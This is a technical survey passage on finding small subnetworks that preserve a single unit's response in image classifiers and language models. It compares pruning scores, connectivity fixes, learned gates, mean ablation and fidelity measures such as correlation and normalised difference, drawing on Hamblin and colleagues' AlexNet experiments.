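Hamblin and colleagues compared the original and rescaled scores by building subnetworks for 20 randomly chosen filters in a version of AlexNet that they had fine-tuned with a penalty pushing whole kernels and filters towards zero. At a kept fraction of 0.1, the original scores kept almost all the kernels in the first layer, while the rescaled scores kept only 35–60% of them. Keeping nearly the whole first layer adds few kernels to the subnetwork, because that layer reads only three colour channels. In their wider comparison across models and kept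 fractions, rescaling raised fidelity for some units and lowered it for others, so it makes sense to build both subnetworks and use whichever matches the unit better.

A more cautious approach avoids some of the comparisons. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, rescale scores only in AlexNet's fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They prune those layers until the unit's performance falls below a chosen threshold and then prune the convolutional layers, so weights in the two groups are never ranked against each other.

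In untrained networks, the number of connections kept in each layer can matter more than which ones are kept. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, confirmed earlier findings that moderately pruned networks train about as well after the surviving connections are randomly reshuffled within each layer. This does not justify choosing kernels at random for a trained unit, because the weights already have their final values and the network won't be trained further to adapt to a different selection.

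### When the kept kernels do not join up

A kernel can carry information about the image to the unit only if other kept kernels complete the route, and ranking kernels separately doesn't guarantee this. In the sparsity-regularised AlexNet, Hamblin and colleagues found that the likelihood of losing every route was 0.057 at a kept fraction of 0.01, 0.298 at 0.005 and 0.807 at 0.001. A disconnected unit gives the same response to every photograph. They measured fidelity in these tests by correlation, which is undefined for a constant response, so they counted it as zero. A clear diagram of a subnetwork at the smallest size can only come from a unit that stayed connected, and it may not be typical.

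Even a connected subnetwork may contain dead ends, which are kernels with no path forward to the unit or no path back to the image. Vysogorets and Kempe illustrate this with a network of 21 connections. Removing 11 leaves 10, but five of those touch neurons that the cuts have isolated. The direct sparsity is 11/21, while the effective sparsity, which also counts the dead ends as removed, is 16/21. The subnetwork therefore keeps 48% of the connections but uses only 24%. When they randomly removed 99% of the weights from a small classifier of handwritten digits, only about 0.1% of the original weights, a tenth of those kept, remained in use.

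A researcher can find dead ends by tracing the kept kernels forward from the image and backward from the unit, then discarding any kernel that is not reached in both directions. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) describes a shortcut that uses ordinary training software to set every kept weight to 1 and every removed weight to 0, then check for kept weights that receive no gradient. With the original weights, a kept weight could also receive no gradient because a ReLU is off or because the gradients along two routes cancel.

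Trimming leaves fewer than κ kernels, so a fair comparison between methods should use the effective count. Vysogorets and Kempe adjust the number of connections they remove until the effective sparsity is close to the target. They also found that stepwise methods leave almost no dead ends. A connection with no route to the output has a gradient of zero, so it ranks last and is removed in the next round.

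Another option is to require connectivity while choosing the connections. Language-model researchers often do this, although their connections usually join whole blocks rather than single channels. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), the search starts with only the output. At each step it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those leading into a part already selected, and afterwards it deletes any part with no path back to the input. This greedy search can miss a strong early connection if its path to the output runs through a weak later one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, found the greedy search necessary for only one of its scoring techniques and otherwise took the top-scoring connections directly.

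*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adds complete paths instead. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring connection not yet included, finds the input-to-output path through it with the greatest total score, and adds that whole path. The resulting subnetwork always connects input to output, but its size is harder to control because each round may add several connections. In a network trained to compute shortest paths through a graph, the method reduced 18,240 connections to the 10 that theory predicted. This was a favourable case because training had included a penalty that favours sparse weights. Even ranking connections by weight size found the same 10.

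Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether choosing the best connected subnetwork exactly gives better results on language models. They used integer linear programming to search for the selection with the highest total score, subject to a limit on the number of connections and a rule against dead ends. This produced much higher total scores than greedy search. But across six combinations of model and task, the subnetwork's behaviour was closer to the full model's in three and further from it in the other three. This suggests that connectivity is not the main obstacle. Nikankin and colleagues blame the scores, which they say do not measure the connections' real importance well enough for a better search to help.

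### Biases with nothing left to adjust

A filter sums the outputs of its kernels and then adds its bias, so it still outputs that bias at every position if pruning removes all of its kernels. With a bias of 0.5, a kernel in the next layer whose weights add up to 2 outputs a constant 1 for every input image. Pruning methods normally leave biases alone, as Vysogorets and Kempe note, so these constants remain unless a researcher removes them.

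Hamblin and colleagues call a subnetwork "masked" if it keeps all its biases and "pruned" if it drops the biases of filters with no incoming kernels. They use the pruned version for diagrams because a filter missing from the diagram could otherwise affect the unit through its bias.

Biases also complicate the removal of dead ends. Deleting a kernel with no path forward to the unit never changes the unit's response, but a kernel that has lost its path back to the image may still pass on a constant from a leftover bias, so deleting it can change the response. Hamblin and colleagues describe the trimmed subnetwork as functionally equivalent to the untrimmed one, which is strictly true only if no such constants reach the unit.

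In the regularised AlexNet, removing the leftover biases made a difference only at kept fractions below 0.1. The effect was usually small, and sometimes the correlation with the original response improved. But adding a constant to every response doesn't change the correlation. If a unit's responses to three photographs change from 1, 2 and 3 to 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is still perfect, although the error in the pruning problem would be 5 on each photograph. A lost bias lowers the correlation only if it also alters the pattern of responses, for example by switching ReLUs on or off for some photographs. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging how far the responses moved in absolute terms.

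Andrade and Konkle deal with the shift by refitting only the output unit's bias after pruning. This makes an exception to the rule against retraining, but adding a constant cannot change the differences between the unit's responses to different images, so the refit cannot learn a new computation.

### The procedure in pseudocode

Setting T = 1 in the following pseudocode gives one-shot removal. With more steps, removed kernels can return, as in FORCE. Ranking only the kernels in `keep` would give Iterative SNIP.

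```
inputs: trained network, unit f, target inputs X, budget κ, steps T

R    = all kernels with a path to f
m    = number of kernels in R
keep = R

for t = 1 to T:
    k = round( m * (κ/m)^(t/T) )
    set kernels outside keep to zero
    for each kernel j in R:
        S[j] = sum over x in X of score(j, f, x)
               # original weights, gradients from the current network
    optional: rescale S to 0–1 within each layer
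    keep = the k kernels in R with the highest S

remove from keep every kernel not on a path from image to f
if keep is empty: stop and report "disconnected"

restore the original weights of kernels in keep; set the rest to zero
optional: zero the bias of each earlier filter with no kernels in keep
run f on X and compare with the full network's responses
```

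## Learning which parts to keep by gradient descent

Nikankin and colleagues found that a more thorough search over the same scores did not reliably give a better subnetwork, which is a reason to try a method that doesn't use scores. The alternative is to attach a gate to each node or connection, run the network with the gates in place, and adjust them by gradient descent. The training loss penalizes changes to the output and each gate left open. The network's own weights stay fixed.

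### Gates that can be partly open

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, developed an early version for image classifiers, which they called distillation guided routing. (Distillation means training one network to match another's outputs.) It handles one photograph at a time and multiplies each node's activation by a gate. In AlexNet, Wang and colleagues gated the output channels of the five convolutional layers. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, write the method as a search for the gates λ that minimise

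L( f(x), f(x; λ ⊙ a) ) + γ Σⱼ |λⱼ|, with every λⱼ ≥ 0

Here a is the list of activations for the photograph x, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, L measures the gap between the two outputs, and γ sets how heavily open gates are penalized. The second term, called an L1 penalty, tends to push many gates to zero. In VGG-16 the method could shut off about 87% of the network without changing the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues point out that the same formula applies when f is a hidden neuron instead of a category output.

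A partly open gate neither keeps nor removes its connection. In the earlier example, f = 3h₁ + h₂ − h₃ with h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = h₃ = 2, keeping only h₁ reproduces the response of 0.3 exactly, with a penalty of γ. Opening the gate on h₂ to 0.15 and shutting the other two also gives 0.3, but the penalty is only 0.15γ, so minimising it selects the wrong connection. Rounding the gate then fails to give a subnetwork with the right response, because rounding down to 0 gives a response of 0 and rounding up to 1 gives a response of 2. Gates above 1 also cause a problem. Setting the gate on a to 2 and the gate on b to 0 turns 2a + 2b into 4a, a new computation of the kind that the rule against retraining excludes.

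The result also depends on the gates' starting values. Wang and colleagues started every gate at 1. Khakzar and colleagues criticise the method for keeping some neurons that were silent in the full network. They found that starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 moved the result much further from the set of neurons that were originally active.

### Gates that are either open or shut

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses gates that are either on or off. Its networks are small transformer language models that predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) in Python code. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or an entry that a layer reads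 from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has one gate, which has the same setting for all tokens and inputs.

A parameter τᵢ, limited to values between −1 and 1, controls the gate of node i:

gᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

x̃ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) · μᵢ

The node's activation is xᵢ, and its average over the model's training data is μᵢ. The rest of the network receives x̃ᵢ, which equals xᵢ when the gate is open and μᵢ when it is shut.

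Each training step runs a batch of examples through the gated network and computes a joint loss, which is the loss on the task plus a small constant times the number of open gates. Gradient descent needs to know how this loss changes with τᵢ, but a step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its true derivative gives no guidance. Gao and colleagues keep the hard step when they run the network forward and pretend on the backward pass that it was a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve σ. For the task loss L this gives

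∂L/∂τᵢ ≈ ∂L/∂x̃ᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ) · σ′(τᵢ)

The product of the first two factors is a first-order saliency score, except that it estimates the effect of replacing the activation with its average instead of zero. Training recomputes this score at every step in the currently open subnetwork and keeps its sign. The last factor stays well above zero within the permitted range. For a standard sigmoid, it is 0.25 at τ = 0 and about 0.20 at −1 and 1, so a shut gate still receives a gradient and can reopen.

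When training ends, the number of open gates may be far from the number needed, so Gao and colleagues search by bisection for the size at which the subnetwork just reaches a target loss. They also fit a scale and a shift to the model's final outputs, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. They are unsure whether this last adjustment is principled.

This algorithm preserves the loss on a task. It does not preserve the activation of any hidden unit, and it does not even require the subnetwork to agree with the full model. If the full model gets an example wrong, a subnetwork that gets it right has a lower loss. To preserve one unit on a target input set x₁, …, xₙ, one would train the gates on

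Σᵢ | f(xᵢ) − f_g(xᵢ) | + c · Σⱼ gⱼ

where f_g is the unit's response with the gates g in place and c is the price of an open gate. To get a diagram like Hamblin and colleagues', each gate would go on a kernel instead of a node. The final scale and shift would have to go, because they could hide an error in the size of the response.

### Replacing removed nodes with their averages

Fixing a removed node at its average is called mean ablation, and it tends to change the unit's response less than setting the node to zero. Suppose a node takes the values 5, 6 and 7 equally often and feeds the unit through a weight of 2. Setting the node to zero lowers the response by 10, 12 or 14, while fixing it at 6 changes the response by at most 2. Fixing it at 6 is equivalent to cutting the connection and adding 12 to the unit's bias, so a mean-ablated subnetwork keeps a constant contribution from each node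 it leaves out.

The choice of dataset for the average therefore matters. Suppose a node is active whenever the current token is inside a string, and all of a task's examples are inside strings. If the average came from those examples, shutting the node's gate would leave it permanently on, and the subnetwork could use the node without the node being counted as part of it. Gao and colleagues average over all the training data, where most tokens are outside strings. Shutting the gate then leaves the node mostly off, so the gate has to stay open if the task needs the node.

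A node's average can also be a value it never takes. A node that is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half averages 5, and later layers may respond to a 5 in ways that training never shaped. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that unnatural values should hurt performance much more often than they help, which would make subnetworks look larger than they need to be. They also describe a stricter test, which replaces each removed node's value with one drawn at random from those it takes on real data. Early experiments suggested that this test was much harder to pass.

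### Gates on connections

A node's gate opens or shuts all of its connections together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts gates on the individual connections between a language model's components, its attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons). A component can be cut off from one later component while still feeding another. When a gate is shut, the connection carries the activation from a corrupted version of the input, such as the same sentence with a different name. The training objective is to match the full model's predictions, which is closer to preserving a unit's response than Gao and colleagues' task loss is.

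In a model with 13 billion parameters, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 of about 3.9 million connections, and the resulting subnetwork solved 79% of a set of true-or-false logic problems, compared with 82% for the full model. Edge Pruning also recovered exactly the right connections in two small transformers compiled from known programs. However, replacing removed activations with ones from corrupted inputs can hide the loss of parts that matter. Gao and colleagues tried a similar replacement, using activations from paired prompts, and found that good scores were easier to get but the resulting subnetworks were unsatisfying. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, the parts that copy the name have the same activations in both, so removing them has no visible effect.

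### Training the network to be sparse first

Gao and colleagues train models whose weights are almost all zero, because they expect the subnetworks of an ordinary trained network to be large and hard to read. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a dense network packs the computations of a much larger sparse network into too few neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. Training starts with a fully dense model. After each step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the number of entries they keep. In the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places cannot easily spread a concept over many of them.

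To compare these models with dense ones, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. For a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well overall, the sparse model's subnetworks had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections on average.

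The subnetwork for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double quotation marks and negative on single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark comes next. These neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so the diagram leaves out 32, far fewer than the hand-drawn diagrams of InceptionV1 leave out.

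This was one of three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose to study closely because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing by hand the nodes that the algorithm had failed to prune. The other two were less tidy. For a task about nested lists, the main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the mechanism without examples of the task. The model appeared to measure nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

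They also reversed the pruning, fixing the subnetwork's nodes at their average values and leaving the rest of the model alone. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the selected nodes are necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation. However, Jacob Drori's critical replication (2026) disputes that such subnetworks work the way the full model does.

At a fixed total size, a sparser model is easier to interpret but predicts code less well. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both interpretability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect to train competitive models this way.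 In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations, so that changing a node in the sparse model has the expected effect on the dense one.

### Pruning after training does not have the same effect

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether sparse weights alone make subnetworks simpler. If they did, deleting most of the weights from an ordinary trained network would produce simpler subnetworks with less computation. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs, mostly using Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size times the activity of their inputs. Zhang then fine-tuned the pruned networks to recover accuracy. Because fine-tuning changes a network even without pruning, Zhang also compared them with an unpruned copy that was only fine-tuned.

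For each of 100 categories, Zhang trained gates with Gao and colleagues' method to find a set of nodes that reproduces the network's own decision on whether a photograph belongs to the category. The network has 74,160 nodes that can be kept or fixed at their averages. A subnetwork can be smaller because it is less accurate, so Zhang trimmed all the networks' subnetworks for a category to the same level of agreement with their full networks. Zhang measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 when every decision matches. The common level averaged 0.69.

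The original network needed 15.0% of its nodes on average. Networks pruned with Wanda needed 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more, and those pruned by weight size alone needed about 2.1 points more. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning without pruning added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. These differences are small, but in every comparison the subnetworks became less simple. The pruned networks' subnetworks had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights at the two levels of pruning, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They held at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before.

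The sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues report is in connections, so it does not by itself show that their sparse models spread each task over fewer nodes. A network with few nonzero weights has few connections between any set of nodes, so some of the reduction would appear even if the sparse models needed just as many nodes. Fewer connections still make a diagram easier to read, and a mechanism with 12 nodes is small by either measure.

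Zhang argues that the outcomes differ because training under a sparsity constraint can organise the computation around that constraint, while later pruning only deletes weights from a computation that formed in a dense network. This is plausible but untested, since the two experiments also differ in data type, network size and task difficulty. Hamblin and colleagues' sparsity-regularised AlexNet is an intermediate case, because its sparsity penalty acted during fine-tuning.

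The size comparison also depends on how the subnetworks are extracted. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard spread before each block. Fixing most nodes at their averages reduces the spread, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang prevented this by never allowing more amplification than in the full network. Without that limit, the pruned networks' subnetworks were slightly smaller than the original's, although the difference could have been due to chance. Replacing removed nodes with activations from other photographs, instead of averages, raised the share of the original network that was kept from about 15% to 19.8% on a sample of 20 categories. With this change, the 70%-pruned network's subnetworks were still larger than the original's, but the 90%-pruned network's were no longer clearly different in size.

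A separate test shows that the learned subnetworks contain weights that matter to their categories. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without any fine-tuning and then, for each category, restored some of the weights inside the subnetwork that had been found in the dense network. With Wanda as the pruning method, this undid 93% of the total damage to the categories' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other categories' subnetworks or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Pruning had lowered accuracy on the American alligator, the worst affected category, from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights from its own subnetwork brought it back to 92%.

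### Learned masks compared with scores

Both Gao and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues found that learned gates gave better subnetworks than first-order scores. In Gao and colleagues' models, training the gates produced much smaller subnetworks than keeping the top-scoring nodes, at every target loss. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how much compute the methods used. They tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. All three methods in the table removed 96.6% of the connections. Mismatch is the KL divergence between the predictions of the subnetwork and the full model, which is zero if they are identical. Choosing randomly between the two names would give a mismatch of 0.69.

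| Method | Mismatch, 200 examples | Time | Mismatch, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scores | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Removing connections one at a time | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Learned gates (Edge Pruning) | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, the scores took less than a hundredth as long as the gates, but the subnetwork they chose was useless. Extra examples did not help, which suggests that the problem was the scores themselves and not noise in estimating them. The gates were faster on the large dataset only because Bhaskar and colleagues gave them the same number of training steps in both cases. The contrast is also larger on this task than on two simpler ones, where the three methods performed much more similarly until few connections remained.

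The times don't include the search for good settings. Gao and colleagues ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task, and the early runs were usually poor. This is a lot of computation for a researcher who wants subnetworks for hundreds of units, whereas scores need one backward pass per input for each unit. A ranking also gives subnetworks of every size at once. Gates can be ranked by their parameters, but the smaller subnetworks this produces are not very good. Zhang found that retraining with a higher penalty gave subnetworks that were as accurate as those made by trimming the old ones, but used about 7 percentage points fewer of the nodes.

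The main advantage of gates is that each one's gradient depends on which others are open. In the example of f = 3h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where rescoring never helps, suppose the gates are trained on the squared gap between the pruned and original responses. While all three are open, the gap is zero and only the penalty affects them. If the penalty shuts the gate on h₂ first, the response drops from 0.3 to −1.7. The gradient then pushes the gate on h₂ to reopen and the gate on h₃ to shut, equally hard, and pushes the gate on h₁ to stay open. If h₃ shuts first, only h₁ is left and the response returns to 0.3. If h₂ reopens first, all three gates are open again. Gradient descent can therefore find the combination that ranking always misses, but it isn't guaranteed to.

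The same flexibility lets training find combinations that reproduce the desired answers by a rule the network never used. Zhang trained gates to make the network treat photographs of one category as if they belonged to an unrelated one. With the weights unchanged, subnetworks with 19% of the nodes did this correctly on 92.9% of new photographs. With random relabellings, which have no rule to find, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%, so the gates had not simply memorised the training photographs. Selection alone can therefore create new behaviour without retraining the weights, at least when a subnetwork can keep thousands of nodes. In the network with 90% of its weights removed, subnetworks trained on the correct labels separated their categories more accurately than that network itself (90.4% against 82.6%).

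Zhang used the network's own decisions as the training target so that a subnetwork would not be rewarded for improving on the network. The choice of nodes is still not unique. Two runs with the photographs in the same order gave subnetworks of similar size, but they shared only 65% of the nodes that appeared in either. Changing the order had a larger effect on size. When all the photographs of the category came before any others, the 90%-pruned network seemed to need 6.1 percentage points more of its nodes than the original, compared with 1.5 points when the order was shuffled. Bhaskar and colleagues guard against overfitting by choosing connections on one set of examples and measuring the mismatch on another. The equivalent for a single unit is to train the gates on some of the target inputs and measure fidelity on the rest.

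## How the unit's response degrades as connections are removed

A ranking or a learned mask can produce a subnetwork of almost any size, so fidelity, meaning how closely the unit's responses match the original ones, can be measured at each size. Hamblin and colleagues used two measures of fidelity, which can give completely different results for the same subnetwork.

### Two measures of fidelity

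Write fᵢ for the unit's response to photograph i in the full network and gᵢ for its response in the subnetwork. The first measure is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

|R| = | Σᵢ (fᵢ − f_mean)(gᵢ − g_mean) | / √( Σᵢ (fᵢ − f_mean)² · Σᵢ (gᵢ − g_mean)² )

It equals 1 when a straight line converts one list exactly into the other, and 0 when the lists have no linear relationship. The second measure is the normalised difference, which is the average error as a share of the average original response:

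D = Σᵢ | fᵢ − gᵢ | / Σᵢ fᵢ

A perfect copy has a D of 0, and a unit that has stopped responding altogether has a D of 1. (In an early version of the paper, the formula divides the summed error by the average response, so its value would grow with the number of photographs. Hamblin and colleagues describe the result as a proportion, so this must be a slip.)

Suppose the unit's original responses to four photographs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how four possible subnetworks score on the two measures.

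| Responses in the subnetwork | Correlation, absolute value | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | undefined, counted as 0 | 0.4 |

The first subnetwork has lost nine tenths of the response but kept its pattern, so the correlation is perfect. The second has reversed the pattern. A wheel detector, for example, would now respond most to the photographs that had excited it least. The correlation is still perfect because it is an absolute value. With the sign kept, R would be −1, which would show the reversal. The third subnetwork makes a single error and has the lowest correlation of the first three.

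The normalised difference has the opposite weakness. The fourth subnetwork, which responds identically to every photograph, scores better on it than the first, which still ranks all four photographs correctly. The measure is also unreliable when the original responses average close to zero, because it divides by that average. This can happen before the ReLU, where a filter's output can be negative. Responses of 3, −1, −1 and −1, for example, average zero. Correlation avoids this problem, and Hamblin and colleagues used it for broad samples of photographs. They used the normalised difference for sets of image patches that strongly excite the unit, where the average is well above zero and the strength of the response matters.

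Errors can also be sizable even when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.99, the errors that remain after the best rescaling of the subnetwork's responses have a standard deviation 14% as large as that of the original responses. At 0.9, it is 44% as large. This ratio is √(1 − R²), where R is the correlation, and it falls slowly until R is very close to 1.

A few extreme responses can also dominate the correlation. For example, a unit might respond with 100 to one photograph out of 2,000 and vary randomly between 0 and 1 on the others. A subnetwork that matches the strong response but produces unrelated noise on the other photographs would have a correlation of about 0.98. Real filters are rarely this selective, but many detectors respond strongly to only a small share of photographs. For them, the correlation mostly reflects how well the subnetwork handles that share. This may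 be what a researcher wants from a wheel detector, but the correlation doesn't measure well how the subnetwork handles weaker responses.

The pruning problem uses the sum of absolute errors, without dividing it by anything, so neither measure matches it exactly. For a fixed set of photographs, minimising D is the same as minimising that sum, but maximising the correlation is not, because correlation ignores any overall change in scale. Removing many excitatory kernels will often shrink a response, so subnetworks can do much better on correlation than on the error they are supposed to minimise.

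### Comparing the scores across five classifiers

In their main experiment, Hamblin and colleagues pruned five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and the version of AlexNet they had fine-tuned for sparsity. They chose 60 filters at random from each. In the AlexNet models, they took 20 from each of the last three convolutional layers. For every filter, they scored the kernels on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, two from each of its 1,000 categories. They then built subnetworks at kept fractions from 0.99 down to 0.001 and correlated each subnetwork's responses to these photographs with the filter's original responses.

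They compared the three gradient-based scores, SNIP, ActGrad and FORCE, with two baselines: ranking kernels by magnitude and removing them at random. Random removal shows how much pruning a unit tolerates without any ranking, so the benefit of a ranking is how much more of the unit's response it preserves.

The three gradient-based scores performed similarly, and all preserved the responses better than magnitude did. ActGrad was slightly ahead in places, most clearly in the ordinary AlexNet. An early version of the paper also reports that FORCE led by about 0.08 in correlation at the smallest sizes. This is weak evidence that rescoring helps, because many of the smallest subnetworks lose every route to the unit and count as zero. The gap could come from a few more filters staying connected under FORCE than under the other methods.

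Agreement among the scores doesn't show that they found nearly the best subnetworks. All three are first-order estimates, and SNIP and ActGrad share the same signed sum for each kernel, so all three are likely to make similar mistakes about connections that cancel or duplicate one another. Learned gates did far better than first-order scores in the language-model experiments, which suggests that better subnetworks may exist here too. Hamblin and colleagues did not include learned gates in their comparison.

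The main weakness of the experiment is that it used the same 2,000 photographs to choose the kernels and to test the subnetwork. A kernel that happens to matter for an odd detail in a few of these photographs gets a higher score and then improves the test result, although it may be useless on new ones. Ranking is less prone to this than training because it cannot adjust any weights. But at a kept fraction of 0.001, where a filter may have a dozen kernels left, one accidental choice could matter a good deal. The measured correlations are therefore probably somewhat too high as estimates for new photographs, though the amount cannot be determined from this experiment. In their later work on AlexNet's category outputs, Andrade and Konkle tested their subnetworks on photographs they had not used for extraction.

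### Some units survive much heavier pruning than others

The main experiment summarises each method by its median over filters, which is useful for comparing scores but a poor guide to any particular unit. If about half the filters have a correlation of 0.95 and the rest 0.2, a change in one filter can move the median from one value to the other. To see the whole distribution, Hamblin and colleagues extracted subnetworks for every filter in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNet models, 896 per model. They used only ActGrad because FORCE would have taken too long.

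In the sparsity-regularised model, nearly all the filters' responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the original responses after half of their kernels were removed. When fewer than about a fifth remained, the differences between filters grew. Some quickly lost their original response pattern, while a few preserved it well even with 0.1% of their kernels. No single fraction of kernels is therefore enough for all units, and a researcher has to measure each unit separately.

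The medians are especially uninformative at the smallest sizes. In the regularised model, most subnetworks at a kept fraction of 0.001 are disconnected from the unit and count as zero, so the median is zero however well the others perform. At 0.005, about three tenths are disconnected, and the median falls at roughly the 29th percentile of those still connected. A steep drop in the curve can therefore come from a gradual loss of fidelity in most units or a complete loss in some. These need different remedies, because adding back a single missing kernel might reconnect a unit, whereas a gradual loss suggests that many small contributions are missing.

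If a subnetwork with 1% of the kernels has a correlation of 0.98, then a subnetwork that small can closely preserve the unit's response. A correlation of 0.3 doesn't rule this out, because the ranking may have missed a much better subnetwork of the same size. In the earlier example of f = 3h₁ + h₂ − h₃, someone who looked only at the ranked subnetworks would wrongly conclude that the unit needs all three connections. The spread among the 896 filters may therefore reflect both how many kernels each filter needs and how well ActGrad ranks those kernels.

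Keeping 0.1% of the kernels also leaves more of them for a filter in the fifth layer than for one in the third, because the fifth-layer filter depends on many more kernels to begin with. But it also needs a longer unbroken path, with at least one kernel in each of five layers instead of three. Subnetworks for filters in different layers are therefore not quite equally simple at the same kept fraction. The absolute number of kernels matters more to someone who wants to read a diagram of the subnetwork.

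### A classifier fine-tuned to use fewer kernels

Hamblin and colleagues included the regularised AlexNet because they expected sparse subnetworks to be easier to find in a network that was already fairly sparse. They used a penalty that Mitsuno, Miyao and Kurita designed to remove unnecessary parts of a network, described in *Hierarchical Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Earlier penalties of this kind treated all the weights attached to a neuron as one group and ignored the individual kernels within that group. Mitsuno and colleagues made each kernel a group within a larger group.

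In the version that Hamblin and colleagues used, a larger group contains all the kernels that read the same input channel. Let s_ij be the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel that joins input channel j to filter i. For one layer, the penalty is

R_½ = Σⱼ ( Σᵢ √s_ij )²

Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when the weight is concentrated in one kernel than when it is divided between several that read the same channel. If two filters read the same channel and each kernel has a total of 4, the penalty is (2 + 2)² = 16. If one kernel has a total of 8 and the other is zero, the penalty is 8. It is also 8 if the two kernels with a total of 4 read different channels, because each channel adds 4 separately. The penalty therefore favors having fewer filters read the same channel. This may make the units less entangled, since two units that draw on different channels have fewer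 kernels in common.

The penalty also rises fastest when weight is added to kernels that are already weak. Suppose two kernels take input from the same channel, one with a total of 4 and the other with a total of 0.01. The penalty rises by 1.05 for each unit of weight added to the strong kernel and by 21 for each unit added to the weak one. Gradient descent will therefore tend to shrink the weak kernel towards zero and leave the strong one mostly alone, unless the weak kernel improves the classifier's accuracy enough to offset the penalty.

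Hamblin and colleagues added an ordinary L1 penalty, R₁, which is the sum of all the absolute weights. Their complete training loss was

L = L_class + 0.0012 · Σ R_½ + 0.0008 · Σ R₁

where L_class is the usual classification loss and the sums run over the convolutional layers. They started from a trained AlexNet and fine-tuned it for 50 passes through the training data. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring category was correct, fell from 56.55% to 53.03%. They compared it with the original network and not with a copy fine-tuned without the penalty, so the difference of 3.5 percentage points may not be due to the penalty alone.

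After fine-tuning, many kernels were close to zero. The share whose average absolute weight was above 0.001 was 100% in the first layer, then 82%, 54%, 63% and 58% in the next four. The result at half size is therefore less surprising, because for a filter in one of the later layers, much of the half that ActGrad removes can be kernels that fine-tuning had already reduced almost to zero. Results at kept fractions well below 0.5 are more informative, because reaching those fractions requires removing kernels with substantial weights, and the units' results diverge there.

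The regularised model is a reasonable choice for someone willing to sacrifice a little accuracy to get a classifier that is easier to study. The sacrifice is small compared with that of Gao and colleagues' sparse language models. But fine-tuning changes how the units respond and may change which earlier channels they use. A subnetwork from the regularised AlexNet preserves a unit's response in that model, so we can't assume it explains the corresponding unit in the ordinary AlexNet.

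### A filter reduced to 13 kernels

The most heavily pruned example that Hamblin and colleagues drew is conv3:56, a filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. In the first version of their paper, they reduced the 12,864 kernels ahead of it to 210, or 1.6%. They found the diagram still too complex to follow as a static picture, so they built an interactive tool where a reader can click on a filter to see only its incoming and outgoing kernels. In the revised version, they reduced the subnetwork to 13 kernels, about 0.1%, which fit in an ordinary figure.

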